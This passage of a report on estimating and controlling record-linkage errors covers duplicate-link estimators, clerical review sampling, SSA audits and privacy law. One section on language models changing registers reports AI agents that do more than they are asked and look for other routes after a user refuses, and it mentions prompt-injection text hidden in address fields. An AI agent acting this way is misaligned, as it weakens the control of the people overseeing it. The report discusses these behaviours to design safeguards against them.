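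An office can sometimes estimate the total number of false links from the impossible ones, such as a death linked to a patient who later visited a hospital. Suppose that 30% of deaths would conflict with a later hospital visit if the software linked them to random patients. If the office finds 60 such conflicts, it probably has about 200 false links (60 / 0.3), including 140 that cause no such conflict. The calculation fails if false links aren't random. For instance, if the software links a father's death to a son with the same name, the death may conflict with the son's records more often than it would with a random patient's.

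Offices often delete impossible links during quality assurance, without passing them on. This removes the only visible examples of an error that remains elsewhere in the file. A study of English hospital records for patients apparently in two places at once found that false links were associated with premature birth and ethnic group. Anyone studying premature babies needs to know about this association, even after the office has removed the obvious cases.

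The shape of a cluster can also reveal an error. If a single link joins two groups of five records, and all the records within each group link to one another, that link is suspect. If it is wrong, it barely lowers precision, because it is only one of 21 links, but it merges two people's records.

### Changing the threshold

Researchers who receive a linked file without names can't review pairs, but they can check whether their results depend on how strict the linkage was. To allow this, the office has to leave the doubtful links in the file and include the match score for each link. Harron and colleagues tried this on their linked records of English mothers and babies by raising the minimum score from 20 to 45.

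Results that hardly change across linkage thresholds can still all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose 5% of a group of 10,000 people have died. A strict threshold finds 80% of the deaths and makes no false links, which gives a death rate of 4.0%. A looser one finds 90% of the deaths and wrongly links 0.2% of the living, which gives 4.7%, so the true rate is outside the range.

Offices have to choose one score threshold. Stats NZ plots the scores of links that agree almost exactly on names and birth date against the scores of all other links, and sets the threshold where the near-exact links begin to greatly outnumber the others. Staff then look at the links around that point. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) once estimated its false links from the tolerances it had set for the linkage and the clerical review, according to its *Death registrations to Census linkage project* (2013).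 Such an estimate is right only if the software and the clerks kept to those tolerances.

### Counting surplus links

*Probabilistic record linkage and a method to calculate the positive predictive value* (Blakely and Salmond, 2002) describes a way to estimate how many matches are false without knowing the true match for anyone. The method uses records that link more than once when only one link can be right.

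Suppose an office compares 100,000 death records with a census that lists each of those people exactly once. The software links every pair that scores above the threshold and keeps all the links, with these invented results:

| Links from one death record | Number of death records |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,512 |
| 1 | 86,086 |
| 2 | 4,293 |
| 3 | 107 |
| 4 | 2 |

A record with two links has at least one false link, and a record with three has at least two. Counting this way gives 4,513 false links. This is too low, because the software may miss a record's true partner and make a single false link instead, which this method does not count.

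To include those, let p be the chance that the software finds the true partner, and λ the average number of false links per record. Suppose that finding the true partner doesn't affect the number of false links, and that false links follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare coincidences. (Blakely and Salmond used the binomial distribution, which is almost identical in a large file.) The average number of links per record is

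M = p + λ

Next, count the ordered pairs of links within each record. A record with n links has n(n − 1) of them. Each pair contains either the true link and a false one, which adds 2pλ to the average, or two false ones, which adds λ². The average number of pairs is therefore

D = 2pλ + λ²

Since M² = p² + 2pλ + λ², subtracting D leaves p² alone:

p = √(M² − D) and λ = M − p

The table gives M = 0.95 and D = 0.0925, so p = √0.81 = 0.9 and λ = 0.05. Recall is 90% and precision is 0.9 / 0.95, or 94.7%. The file contains about 5,000 false links, nearly 500 more than the simple count.

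Unlike the Fellegi–Sunter calculation, the duplicate method doesn't require the fields to be independent, because false links add to its count whatever caused them. *Documentation of the Process and Results of Linking Cancer Data with Census* describes a New Zealand project that linked cancer records to the census without names and had to allow for dependence between fields. Pacific ethnicity and birth in the Pacific Islands usually go together, and counting both made records of different people look too similar, so the team lowered the scores of such pairs.

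The estimates apply to the linkage before the office resolves duplicate links. In the cancer project, the software kept the link with the highest score and chose at random when scores were equal. If two candidates tie, a random choice is wrong at least half the time.

### When some names are more common than others

The derivation treats every record as equally likely to attract false links. In practice, a person named Smith attracts more than a person named Xalxo. If λ varies between people, M² − D equals p² minus the variance of λ, so the estimate of p is too low. Suppose p is still 0.9, but all the false links belong to a tenth of the people, who have common names and attract one each on average. The true precision is 90%, and the method gives 85%. If they attract four each, the formula requires the square root of a negative number and gives no estimate.

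Dasylva and Goussanou, in *Estimating Linkage Errors under Regularity Conditions*, solved this at Statistics Canada by assuming that records belong to a few hidden classes, each with its own p and λ. The software looks for the class sizes and rates that make the observed numbers of links most likely. Recall is the average of p over all records, and precision is that average divided by the average total number of links.

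The model can also give the chance that a record's only link is false. With a single class, that chance is

(1 − p)λ / (p + (1 − p)λ)

In the death-record example it is 0.55%, so about 470 of the 86,086 single links are wrong.

Dasylva and Goussanou compared three methods on simulated files of 129 people with seven yes-or-no fields, running 1,000 simulations for each of four settings. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of the estimates, in percentage points, for the two extreme settings. In the first, the fields were strongly related and some people attracted more false links than others. In the second, both problems were slight.

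| Method | Precision, related fields | Precision, nearly independent fields | Recall, related fields | Recall, nearly independent fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blakely and Salmond | 10.5 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Hidden classes | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Fellegi and Sunter | 9.2 | 2.1 | 10.3 | 6.1 |

The hidden-class model gave by far the best estimates of precision when fields were related, as names, birthplace and ethnicity are in a real register. Fellegi and Sunter's method estimated precision better when the fields were nearly independent. The test was very small, with a file of only 129 people.

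The model can measure the loss of true pairs to blocking, which clerks never see. If the office treats its blocking rule as the linkage rule, so that every pair in the same block counts as linked, the estimated recall is the share of true pairs that blocking kept. *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage* (Dasylva and Goussanou, 2021) develops this method for a file linked to a complete register without duplicates.

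Completeness matters because the model counts a record with no links as a missed match. If 5% of the people who died had never been in the census, the estimated recall would be 5% too low. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) extends the model to two lists that both leave people out, such as a census and its coverage survey, and estimates the linkage errors and the coverage together. The office then has to either link with very high recall or specify how the fields are related in true pairs. The decision on each pair must still depend only on the two records in it, which excludes software that allows each record just one partner.

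### Auditing the sources

Even a perfect linkage carries over the errors in the files it joins. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, published its *Administrative Data Quality Assurance Toolkit* in 2015. It had earlier withdrawn its quality mark from police-recorded crime figures because of doubts about how police forces were recording crime. The toolkit asks statisticians to document four things:

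- how and why the body that runs the service collects the data;
- what the statisticians and the supplier have agreed, and how they keep in touch;
- which checks the supplier carries out;
- which checks the statisticians carry out themselves.

The depth of the audit depends on the risk of errors and on how much the public relies on the figures. An audit can catch faults that no study of links would explain. For example, a statistician might ask what clerks type when they don't know a birth date and learn that it is 1 January. The office can then treat that date as missing before linking.

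Zhang (2012), in *Topics of Statistical Theory for Register-Based Statistics and Data Integration*, follows errors from the source to the published figure in two phases. The first covers errors in a single file, judged by the file's own purpose. The second covers errors that arise when statisticians reuse and combine files for their own purposes. Each phase separates errors in the values from errors in which people are included. For example, Marta Nowak's benefit entry has the wrong month of birth, which is a measurement error in the first phase. If it stops the software from linking her tax entry, she is missing from the linked file, which is a coverage error in the second phase, and a count of taxpayers on benefits is one too low. By tracing the error back, the statistics office can see whether to repair its linkage or the benefit office's form.

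Values that an office has estimated can be mistaken for evidence in the next phase. Before linking deaths to the 2016 census, the ABS changed imputed names, addresses and birth dates back to missing, according to its *Linking Death registrations to the 2016 Census, 2016-17*. New Zealand's 1996 census file contained 101,789 invented records that made up for people the census had missed. The cancer project removed them before linking, because it could otherwise have linked a real patient to someone who didn't exist.

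### Which methods work for a language model

Official statisticians have begun to discuss such models, but mostly in general terms. *The Application of Large Language Models in Producing Official Statistics* (2026), presented at a conference in May, covers their uses at each stage of producing statistics. It recommends human oversight and ethical governance, but offices would still need to measure error rates, and the existing methods are the obvious place to start.

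Gold samples, clerical review and people with known answers carry over best to language models, because they test the links rather than how the software made them. But each result holds only for the model version and prompt tested. An office also has to keep its gold sample separate from the pairs it used to write the prompt, or it may miss the kind of damage that Shrestha's revised prompt caused.

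If a second language model does the clerical review and both models learned from similar text, they will probably make similar mistakes about unfamiliar names. Agreement between them would then be weak evidence that they are right, and the calculation that gave three missed errors for the two clerks would underestimate the number the models missed.

SoLinks-style estimates work less well for links made by a language model, because they treat all links with the same pattern of agreement as equally likely to be right. A language model may accept one pair of differing surnames and reject another, depending on what it has learned about those names, so the pattern no longer determines how reliable the link is.

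If the prompt includes a date of death and the date of a later hospital visit, a model may reject the pair because the dates conflict, but still accept false pairs without such a conflict. The office would then find almost no impossible links and wrongly conclude that false links were rare. Leaving the dates out of the prompt keeps the test useful, but removes evidence that could have prevented some errors.

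Changing the threshold requires graded scores, which a plain "yes" or "no" answer doesn't provide. RoBERTa did produce scores, but it gave nearly every pair a probability close to 0 or 1. Moving the threshold from 50% to 90% would therefore change few links, and the results would look robust even if they were wrong.

Office staff who compare a language model with their existing software should also be wary of F1, the score that most of the benchmarks report. Doidge and colleagues advise against it for comparing linkage methods. The reason is visible if we rewrite the formula:

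F1 = (true pairs × recall + links made × precision) / (true pairs + links made)

F1 gives more weight to precision and less to recall as a method makes more links, so it weighs false links and missed links differently for methods that make different numbers of links. Reporting precision and recall separately avoids this.

The methods of Blakely and Salmond and of Dasylva and Goussanou could work for a model that compares each pair separately, as in the Missouri cancer test, provided the office keeps every link. They fail if the model is given a whole group of records at once, because its answer on one pair then depends on the others. They also fail for EnsembleLink as it normally runs, because it keeps only the best partner for each record, so surplus links never appear. An office could instead have the rerankers score each candidate separately and count every one above a fixed cutoff, but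 any true partner the search missed would still be a missed match.

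## Checking a language model's changes before and after they enter a register

Statistics offices measure linkage errors on a fixed file. A live register changes every day, and a wrong entry can reach other offices before anyone has sampled it. An office that uses a language model to link, merge or fill in records therefore has to check the changes before and after they take effect, in a way it can sustain. Most of the evidence on these checks comes from conventional matching, benchmarks and software developers who work with AI agents, not from language models on live registers.

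### How many reviews it takes

Suppose clerks review n randomly chosen links and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers check 3,000 links and find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows up to about 1,000 wrong links per million.

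The same sample is weak evidence about any one group. If a minority makes up 1% of the register, only about 30 of the 3,000 links will involve its members, and finding no errors in those 30 shows only that the group's error rate is below about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% in each of ten groups takes 30,000 reviews with no errors found, or 1,000 staff hours at two minutes each.

Two minutes per review is a reasonable guess for ordinary cases. Shipsey and Edwards (2021), in *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy*, set out how ONS planned to check the links between the 2021 census and its coverage survey. In a trial they describe, five clerks made between 17.7 and 53.7 decisions an hour, depending on the clerk and the task. At those speeds, 30,000 reviews would take about 560 to 1,700 hours. They would take 7,500 hours if every case needed the 15 minutes that Schnell and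 Weiand allow for a doubtful one.

A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, still has a 78% chance of at least one error in 3,000 reviews. An office that expects a few errors should plan a larger sample from the start, because adding reviews until the result looks good lowers the real confidence below 95%.

| Errors found | Reviews needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
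| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

Clerks' own mistakes raise these numbers. If clerks overlook one false link in five, the office needs 3,750 clean reviews instead of 3,000.

### Reviewing more where errors are likely or costly

An office can save most of this work by setting strict limits only where an error does serious harm. Suppose a model makes ten kinds of change, and only two of them, such as adding a date of death, can stop someone's payments. The office might require an error rate below 0.1% for those two and below 1% for the other eight. That takes 2 × 3,000 + 8 × 300 = 8,400 reviews with no errors found, or 280 hours, instead of the 1,000 hours needed to hold all ten to 0.1%. Setting different limits for different population groups would be hard to defend, because it would hold some people's records to a lower standard.

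The same amount of reviewing also catches more errors when it focuses on cases where errors are more likely. ONS wanted fewer than 0.1% of its census links to be false, though it later reported its results against a stricter limit of 0.01%. It planned to link records using both fixed rules and probabilistic scoring, and to concentrate reviews on cases where the two methods disagreed or the score was in the middle range. The figures below come from a rehearsal on 2011 data.

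| Result of the two methods | Pairs | Planned reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rules link, high score | 306,000 | 0 |
| Rules link, upper part of the doubtful range | 205,000 | 11,090 |
| Rules link, lower part of the doubtful range | 17,000 | 9,192 |
| Rules link, score too low for a link | 3,109 | all |
| Rules do not link, high score | 185 | all |

The total is about 23,500 reviews. The 17,000 pairs in the third row get nearly as many reviews as the 205,000 in the second row, because Shipsey and Edwards expected the error rate among the 17,000 to be 100 times as high. By the same formula, a simple random sample from those two rows would need about 61,000 pairs instead of 20,000 to be equally precise.

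Pairs far from the match threshold can also need review. In *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), researchers at NHS England and three universities, tested a sampling plan on 50,000 historical records whose true matches were known. They scored about 478,000 pairs with Splink and divided them into ten bands by match probability. One band of 53,000 pairs had an average probability of 2%, yet 71% of its pairs were true matches. A clerk who reviewed only pairs with a probability near 50% would have missed those 38,000 matches.

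Their plan also reviews more pairs from ambiguous records, which have several plausible partners. With 23% of all pairs reviewed, the estimated share of true matches was off by 4 percentage points. With 7% reviewed, it was off by 9. The largest errors were in the middle bands, where they reached 23 points, while the top three bands stayed within about one point. The smaller sample is therefore good enough for checking links that software would accept automatically, but poor for counting the matches the software misses. The overall errors were almost identical in all five runs of each plan, which suggests they come more from bias in the estimates than from chance.

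*QUAIL* (Linaker, Maizey and colleagues, 2026) describes an ONS project that automates this kind of sampling, along with clerical review and the calculation of confidence intervals. It also reports that offices seldom adopt standard methods of checking linkage.

### Why missed matches cost more to find

Clerks can find false matches by sampling the links the software made. Missed matches are among the pairs it rejected or never compared. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) points out that if two files cover the same n people, non-matches outnumber matches by n − 1 to 1. If there are a million people and the software misses 5% of true matches, there are 50,000 missed matches among a trillion pairs, or one in 20 million. Clerks who drew pairs at random would have to read about 200 million to find ten.

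Marchant and Rubinstein's program instead draws pairs unevenly, guided by the software's scores, and updates its choices as people label more pairs. It then corrects the estimate for the uneven drawing. In one test, this cut the number of labels by 83% with no loss of accuracy. The program gives every pair at least a small chance of being drawn, since otherwise it might never draw the pairs that contain errors. But it can only draw from the pairs in its pool, so if the office shrinks the pool by blocking, the estimate leaves out any matches lost to blocking.

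The alternative is to sample people instead of pairs. ONS planned to take 800 survey records that were still unlinked after every other stage and have clerks search the whole census for each person by hand. If the clerks found more than 18 missed matches, ONS would adjust its software and repeat the test. It would then use a final sample of about 2,000 to check whether recall had reached 99.75%. Shipsey and Edwards call this search by far the slowest kind of matching.

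The number of unlinked records clerks need to check depends heavily on how close the software's rate of missed matches is to the limit. ONS expected about 60,000 survey records without a link, and could tolerate missed matches among 2.7% of them. If the true share was 2%, about 640 searches would be enough to show that the software had met the target. At 2.5%, it would take 7,000, and at 2.67%, clerks would have to search for all 60,000 people.

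If an office checks finished merges by sampling 1,000 merged records and looking for false links only among the people in that sample, it will find almost none, because the wrongly linked record is usually outside the sample. In simulations of a patent database, *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) found that estimating precision (the share of links that are correct) this way was "entirely uninformative", while an estimate that accounted for how the cases were sampled was highly accurate.

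### An audit of 13.9 billion transactions

SSA OIG's *Numident Verification Systems* (2026), an audit published in August by the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), examined systems that compare incoming reports of deaths, wages and prison terms with the agency's central file. The systems use fixed rules with set tolerances, not language models. Between 2021 and 2025, four of them processed 13.9 billion transactions, accepted 12.6 billion as matches and left 1.3 billion (9%) unverified.

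The auditors chose 30 of the unverified reports by judgement, ten of each type, and concluded that SSA could have matched all 30 with better criteria. Clerks following SSA's manual would have accepted 26 of them. One system had rejected a death report because of a spelling difference like "Ginnie" versus "Jinnie", and SSA went on to pay the dead person about $47,000. In another case, the first and last names were reversed, and SSA overpaid about $83,000.

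These cases show that the rules were too strict in places, but not how often. The auditors also had SSA run 300 unmatched wage reports, including the ten they had picked, through a more flexible program. With at least 90% confidence, it matched four of the ten hand-picked reports but only three of the other 290, about 1%. The auditors also could not determine how many of the 1.3 billion rejections had nothing to do with names.

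The audit was about reports that failed to match, so the auditors did not test the accuracy of the 12.6 billion accepted matches. A random sample of 3,000 with no errors would have shown that fewer than 0.1% were wrong, which would still allow up to 12.6 million errors. Testing accepted matches matters more if SSA loosens its rules, since a false match on a death report can stop a living person's benefits. SSA OIG's press release *Report Finds SSA Could Improve the Administration of its Programs* promises millions of "additional accurate matches" a year from a 1% increase, but nobody measured how many of the added matches would be false. The auditors recommended regular risk assessments covering both kinds of error. SSA had no record of any for the systems they reviewed, and agreed to carry them out.

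### Before a change reaches the register

An office that adds a language model can order its controls so that those that take little work remove most errors before anyone has to read a case. The first control is to give the model no way to change the register. The model reads copies of records and returns a proposal that lists the record, the field, the current value, the new value and the evidence. A separate, ordinary program makes the change if the proposal passes the remaining checks.

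Withholding a model's permission to write to the register is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described AI agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. Agents are also designed to look for another way to do the task when a user refuses a request.

Rule checks come next, because they cost almost nothing per change. The program should reject a proposal if:

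- it changes a field that the model was not asked to change;
- the new value is impossible, or a merged value appears in none of the original records;
- it joins two people whom a clerk has already judged to be different;
- the record has changed since the model read it.

The program should also stop if a run proposes far more changes than usual. If the model normally proposes 200 birth date corrections a night and one night proposes 20,000, someone should find out why before any of them take effect.

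Where a register already holds the answer, looking it up may work better than asking a model. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested language models on checking whether documents were up to date. Two capable models that could consult a registry were no better at telling faults from correct text than a plain look-up in the same registry, even when the researchers had damaged the registry. The look-up misses any fault that the registry doesn't cover, and the test could not score other faults that the models may have found correctly.

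Seeded test records are cases with known answers, invented or copied, that staff mix into the model's ordinary work. They should include the cases that cause trouble on real registers: twins, women who changed their surnames, placeholder birth dates, names in another script, and address fields that contain instructions to a model. A program has to keep the seeded cases out of the real register.

The SSA audit found that one system could not match surnames of exactly seven letters. A seeded test record for someone named Johnson would probably have exposed the fault at once. Finding it was not enough to get it fixed, since staff knew of the defect by July 2015 and SSA had still not corrected it in August 2025. Seeded records can only find the kinds of failure that staff thought to include, so they supplement random samples but can't replace them.

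### A second source, and why a second model isn't one

Before making a change that could stop someone's payment or prevent them from voting, the office should look for evidence beyond what the model used. Passport data confirmed the citizenship of 506 voters whom Texas had flagged, and HMRC's payroll records could have shown that many parents had never emigrated. Asking a second language model to read the same two records is cheaper and always possible, but it adds no new evidence, and the second model may make the same mistakes.

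Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a linking model accepts 10% of false pairs and a reviewing model accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, 50 of every 10,000 false pairs get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' answers, 213 get past both. If the linking model accepts every false pair that the reviewer accepts, 500 get past both, as many as would get past the reviewer alone.

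Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them but barely changed the share of false statements that both accepted. That share fell by about one percentage point under one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose by half a point under another.

Other research also shows that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so switching to them may not solve the problem.

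Adding more models as reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together they carried about as much information as two independent votes, and the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Human annotators often disagree about such questions, so models would probably do better at comparing birth dates, but pairs of records that are hard for one model may well be hard for all.

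Models that review other models' work also tend to approve it. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a majority vote of 14 models cut the largest assessment error from 17.6% to 14.8%, and to 4.8% after the researchers repaired missing answers. In the same study, a rule that lets a minority of reviewers reject an answer did better.

Most of this research compares models that answer the same question separately. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that one of the main studies did not test one model checking another's output. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, most or all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Song could not tell how much of the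 gain came from using a different model and how much from using a stronger one. A small model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

The office can use a second model to object to changes but not to approve them. If the second model disagrees with a change, the case goes to a clerk. If it agrees, the case still has to pass the other checks. Staff can use seeded records to measure how useful the objections are, but they need to count how many of the first model's own errors the second one catches, not its accuracy on all cases.

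Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no known answers. For records, it would mean asking a model whether two entries belong to the same person and, separately, whether they belong to different people. If the model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. In their tests, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their answers. The check can't find the remaining errors, because the answers there were consistent.

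### Why people can't approve everything

Clerks who must approve every change may miss errors, because it is hard to stay alert when nearly all the changes are correct. Suppose a model proposes 50,000 changes a month and 0.5% of them are wrong. At two minutes each, checking them all takes about 1,670 hours, the work of roughly 11 full-time clerks. Each clerk checks 240 changes in an eight-hour day, of which about one is wrong.

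Software developers who work with AI agents often stop reading the agents' permission requests. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do to the files. Some reports had both problems.

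According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both told the US government that people get used to approval requests from the companies' products and stop examining them. Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Checking is a clerk's job, so clerks, unlike developers, don't lose time on their own work by doing it carefully. But checking was also the job of West Bengal's officers, and they had no time for it because they signed 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day.

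Of the 50,000 monthly changes, clerks could review all 1,000 that are irreversible or could do serious harm, the 3,000 that the model or the rules marked as doubtful, and a random 1,000 of the rest. These 5,000 reviews take about 170 hours, roughly one clerk's month. If the random samples contain no errors for three months in a row, the office has the 3,000 clean reviews it needs for the routine changes.

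The office also has to measure how well the clerks catch errors. If it plants 12 errors in each clerk's daily work and a clerk catches nine, that clerk is probably missing about a quarter of the real errors too. Comparing catch rates in the first and last hours of the day would show the effect of tiredness. Clerks should see the two records before they see the model's answer, so that they form their own view.

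ONS's arrangements for its census clerks are a useful guide for checking a language model. ONS expected most mistakes to come from the clerks, not the software, because the work is repetitive and the clerks get the hard cases. Experts were to re-check about 10% of the clerks' decisions, and a larger share for new clerks. Clerks could pass a case to an expert or undo a mistake. After the trial, the testers recommended a break every 90 minutes in the morning and every hour in the afternoon. The fastest clerk in the trial passed the fewest cases to experts, and the testers wanted to see that clerk's error rate before drawing conclusions from the speed.

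*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests tracking how the share of approved actions changes as reviewers tire, and not letting people give approvals that benefit them. In a register office, the team whose backlog the model is clearing should not decide whether the model's changes go through.

### Flags, logs and missing reasons

Some errors will get through, and staff can find and repair them only if the register keeps a record of each change. Any value a model has changed should carry a provenance flag like the one for imputed values, with the model version added. Other offices that copy the record should also receive the flag.

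For each change, the log holds the old value, the model's reasons, the results of each check and the name of any reviewer. It should be append-only, so software and staff can add entries but can't alter or delete them. It should also include rejected proposals, because some missed matches are among them.

A second audit by SSA's inspector general, *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026), looked at 24,219 living people whom SSA had listed as dead at some point between 2020 and 2024. SSA requires staff who remove a wrong death entry to record why it was there and what evidence supports removing it. In a random sample of 175 people, staff had not recorded the reasons properly in 78 cases (45%), and in 61 of those they had not created the required evidence page at all.

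This sample was random, unlike the 30 unmatched reports, so it supports an estimate for the whole group. Staff probably failed to record the reasons for about 10,800 people, give or take 1,800. This probably happened because the policy for people wrongly listed as dead did not direct staff to the separate procedure that requires the evidence page.

If a death record is corrected without a recorded reason, a clerk who receives another death report for the same person can't tell whether it repeats the old mistake, and the agency can't find out which mistakes are most common. In 2025, SSA recorded 5.6 million deaths and later found 12,504 of them (0.22%) to be wrong, but its records often don't show whether a clerk typed the wrong number or another office sent a false report. Human staff left out these reasons. Software can prevent this by rejecting any change that lacks a reason, whether it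 comes from a model or a clerk, although it can't check that the reason is true.

### Rehearsing reversal and retesting the model

Reversible merges let an office undo a false link, but only a rehearsal shows whether the procedure works. Staff can plant a false merge in a copy of the register, add some later entries for both people, and time how long it takes to separate them. The rehearsal should also trace the error into other systems. For two of the 175 people in the SSA sample, staff had removed the erroneous death entry but failed to reinstate the payment record. That suggests about 280 people in the whole group were affected, though with only two cases the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to nearly 1,000.

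Undoing changes by hand is also slow. If a faulty run changed 10,000 records, repairing them at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours. An office can avoid most of that work by giving each run a number in the log, so that one command restores all the values the run changed, except those someone has since changed again. It can also wait a few days before letting other offices copy new changes.

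Reviews that find no errors are evidence only about the model, prompt and threshold that produced the changes. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, an office that reviews 1,000 routine changes a month will never reach 3,000 for any version. The office can keep a downloaded model unchanged for longer, or do all 3,000 reviews, about 100 hours of work, each time the model is replaced.

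Comparing the old and new models takes less clerk time. The office runs both on the same 100,000 past cases, and clerks review only those on which they disagree. If the models differ on 0.5% of cases, clerks review 500, which takes about 17 hours. The reviews show which model is right more often. They do not reveal errors that both models make, so the new model still needs its own random sample, which should be largest in the first months after a switch.

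## Notice, correction and the law

Data protection laws often require an office to warn people before it acts on a match and to correct their records when they object, so these steps are less optional than sampling links or rehearsing how to undo a merge. Most of these laws are older than language models and apply whatever software made the error. The EU's AI Act deals specifically with AI, but it exempts some of the linking and deduplication done before a decision.

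### The American rules on computer matching

The US Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies use records about people. In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching, which is record linkage between agencies' files for certain purposes. Under subsection (p) of the statute, 5 U.S.C. 552a, an agency that wants to stop, cut or finally refuse someone's payment because of a match, or act against her in another way, must first take three steps:

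1. It independently verifies the information.
2. It sends her its findings and tells her that she can contest them.
3. It waits until her time to respond has passed, which is 30 days unless the programme has its own deadline.

To verify income under the statute, the agency has to confirm the amount, whether the person actually had use of the money, and when she had it. A caseworker who found Marta Nowak's salary listed with a stranger's claim would have to establish that the stranger had received it, and a call to the employer would show that the stranger had not. The same requirement would have ruled out Robodebt's averages, because they did not show when people earned their money.

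An agency's data integrity board, a panel of its own senior officials, can waive verification if the data contain only people's identities and the federal benefits another agency paid them, and the board is highly confident the data are accurate. The agency must still give notice. An agency can also act immediately if waiting would threaten public health or safety.

The rules cover only some matches. The definition in the U.S. Code includes comparisons that check eligibility for cash or in-kind help under federal benefit programmes, or that recover money owed under them. It also includes comparisons of federal payroll and personnel records. Among the matches it leaves out are:

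- those that produce only aggregate statistics without personal identifiers, the first exclusion in the Legal Information Institute's *5 U.S. Code § 552a*, and research that cannot affect decisions about particular people;
- those an agency runs entirely on its own files, unless it intends to act against federal staff;
- those a law enforcement agency runs after it has begun investigating a named person;
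- several kinds of tax matching.

Checks of voter rolls, like those in the SAVE litigation, also appear to fall outside the definition, because a vote is neither cash nor in-kind help. This subsection therefore gives a right to verification to a person who may lose food aid after a match, but not to a flagged voter. The Privacy Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so someone on a work visa has no rights under it.

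The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia pointed to another clause of the 1988 law, under which nothing in that law authorises "a national data bank that combines, merges, or links information on individuals". The clause stops agencies from relying on the 1988 law as permission to build such a data bank, but it doesn't ban one.

### Verification at Social Security

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has more than 3,400 data-exchange agreements with other bodies and expects its data-exchange work to grow by about 10% a year. According to its Office of the Inspector General, SSA must verify outside information before it acts against a beneficiary. The office's auditors examined one method SSA uses, an automatic comparison with its central file. If a state's death report passes this comparison, the software updates the person's payment record.

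That comparison confirms whose record the report belongs to, but not that the person is dead. SSA relies on the state for that. If a clerk at the state office entered the wrong person's number, name and birth date, all three would match.

Subsection (p) also does little about missed matches. Its duty to verify and give notice applies when an agency moves to act against someone, as it might after a false match, but a missed match gives the agency nothing to act on. Between 2021 and 2025, SSA set aside about 52 million wage reports that its software couldn't match to a worker. People whose wages are among them could receive smaller benefits, and this subsection gives them no right to a warning.

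Compensation is hard to win even when an agency breaks the rules. The person must show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. In FAA v. Cooper (2012), the Supreme Court held that the Privacy Act's damages cover financial loss but not distress.

### Correcting a record under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires anyone who holds personal data to keep it accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Article 16 gives people the right to have wrong data corrected and incomplete data completed. The office holding the data normally has a month to respond. While it checks a disputed value, the person can ask it to restrict use of that value. Article 19 then requires the office to report the correction to everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

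Whether a value is accurate depends on what it is used for. A patient's old address may be accurate as a record of where she lived when she entered hospital, but wrong as the place to send next week's appointment letter.

People who ask for a correction may have to prove that the entry is wrong. In Deldits (2025), a refugee in Hungary asked the asylum authority to correct the gender in its register. The EU's Court of Justice held that an authority can ask for evidence that is reasonably necessary to show the error, but cannot demand proof of surgery. It also held that an authority cannot refuse a correction on the grounds that its country has no procedure for making one.

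### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies will mostly rely on the last.

In the SCHUFA case (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a poor score for a person whom a bank then refused a loan, and it argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court reasoned that this would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, since the agency would have made no decision and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

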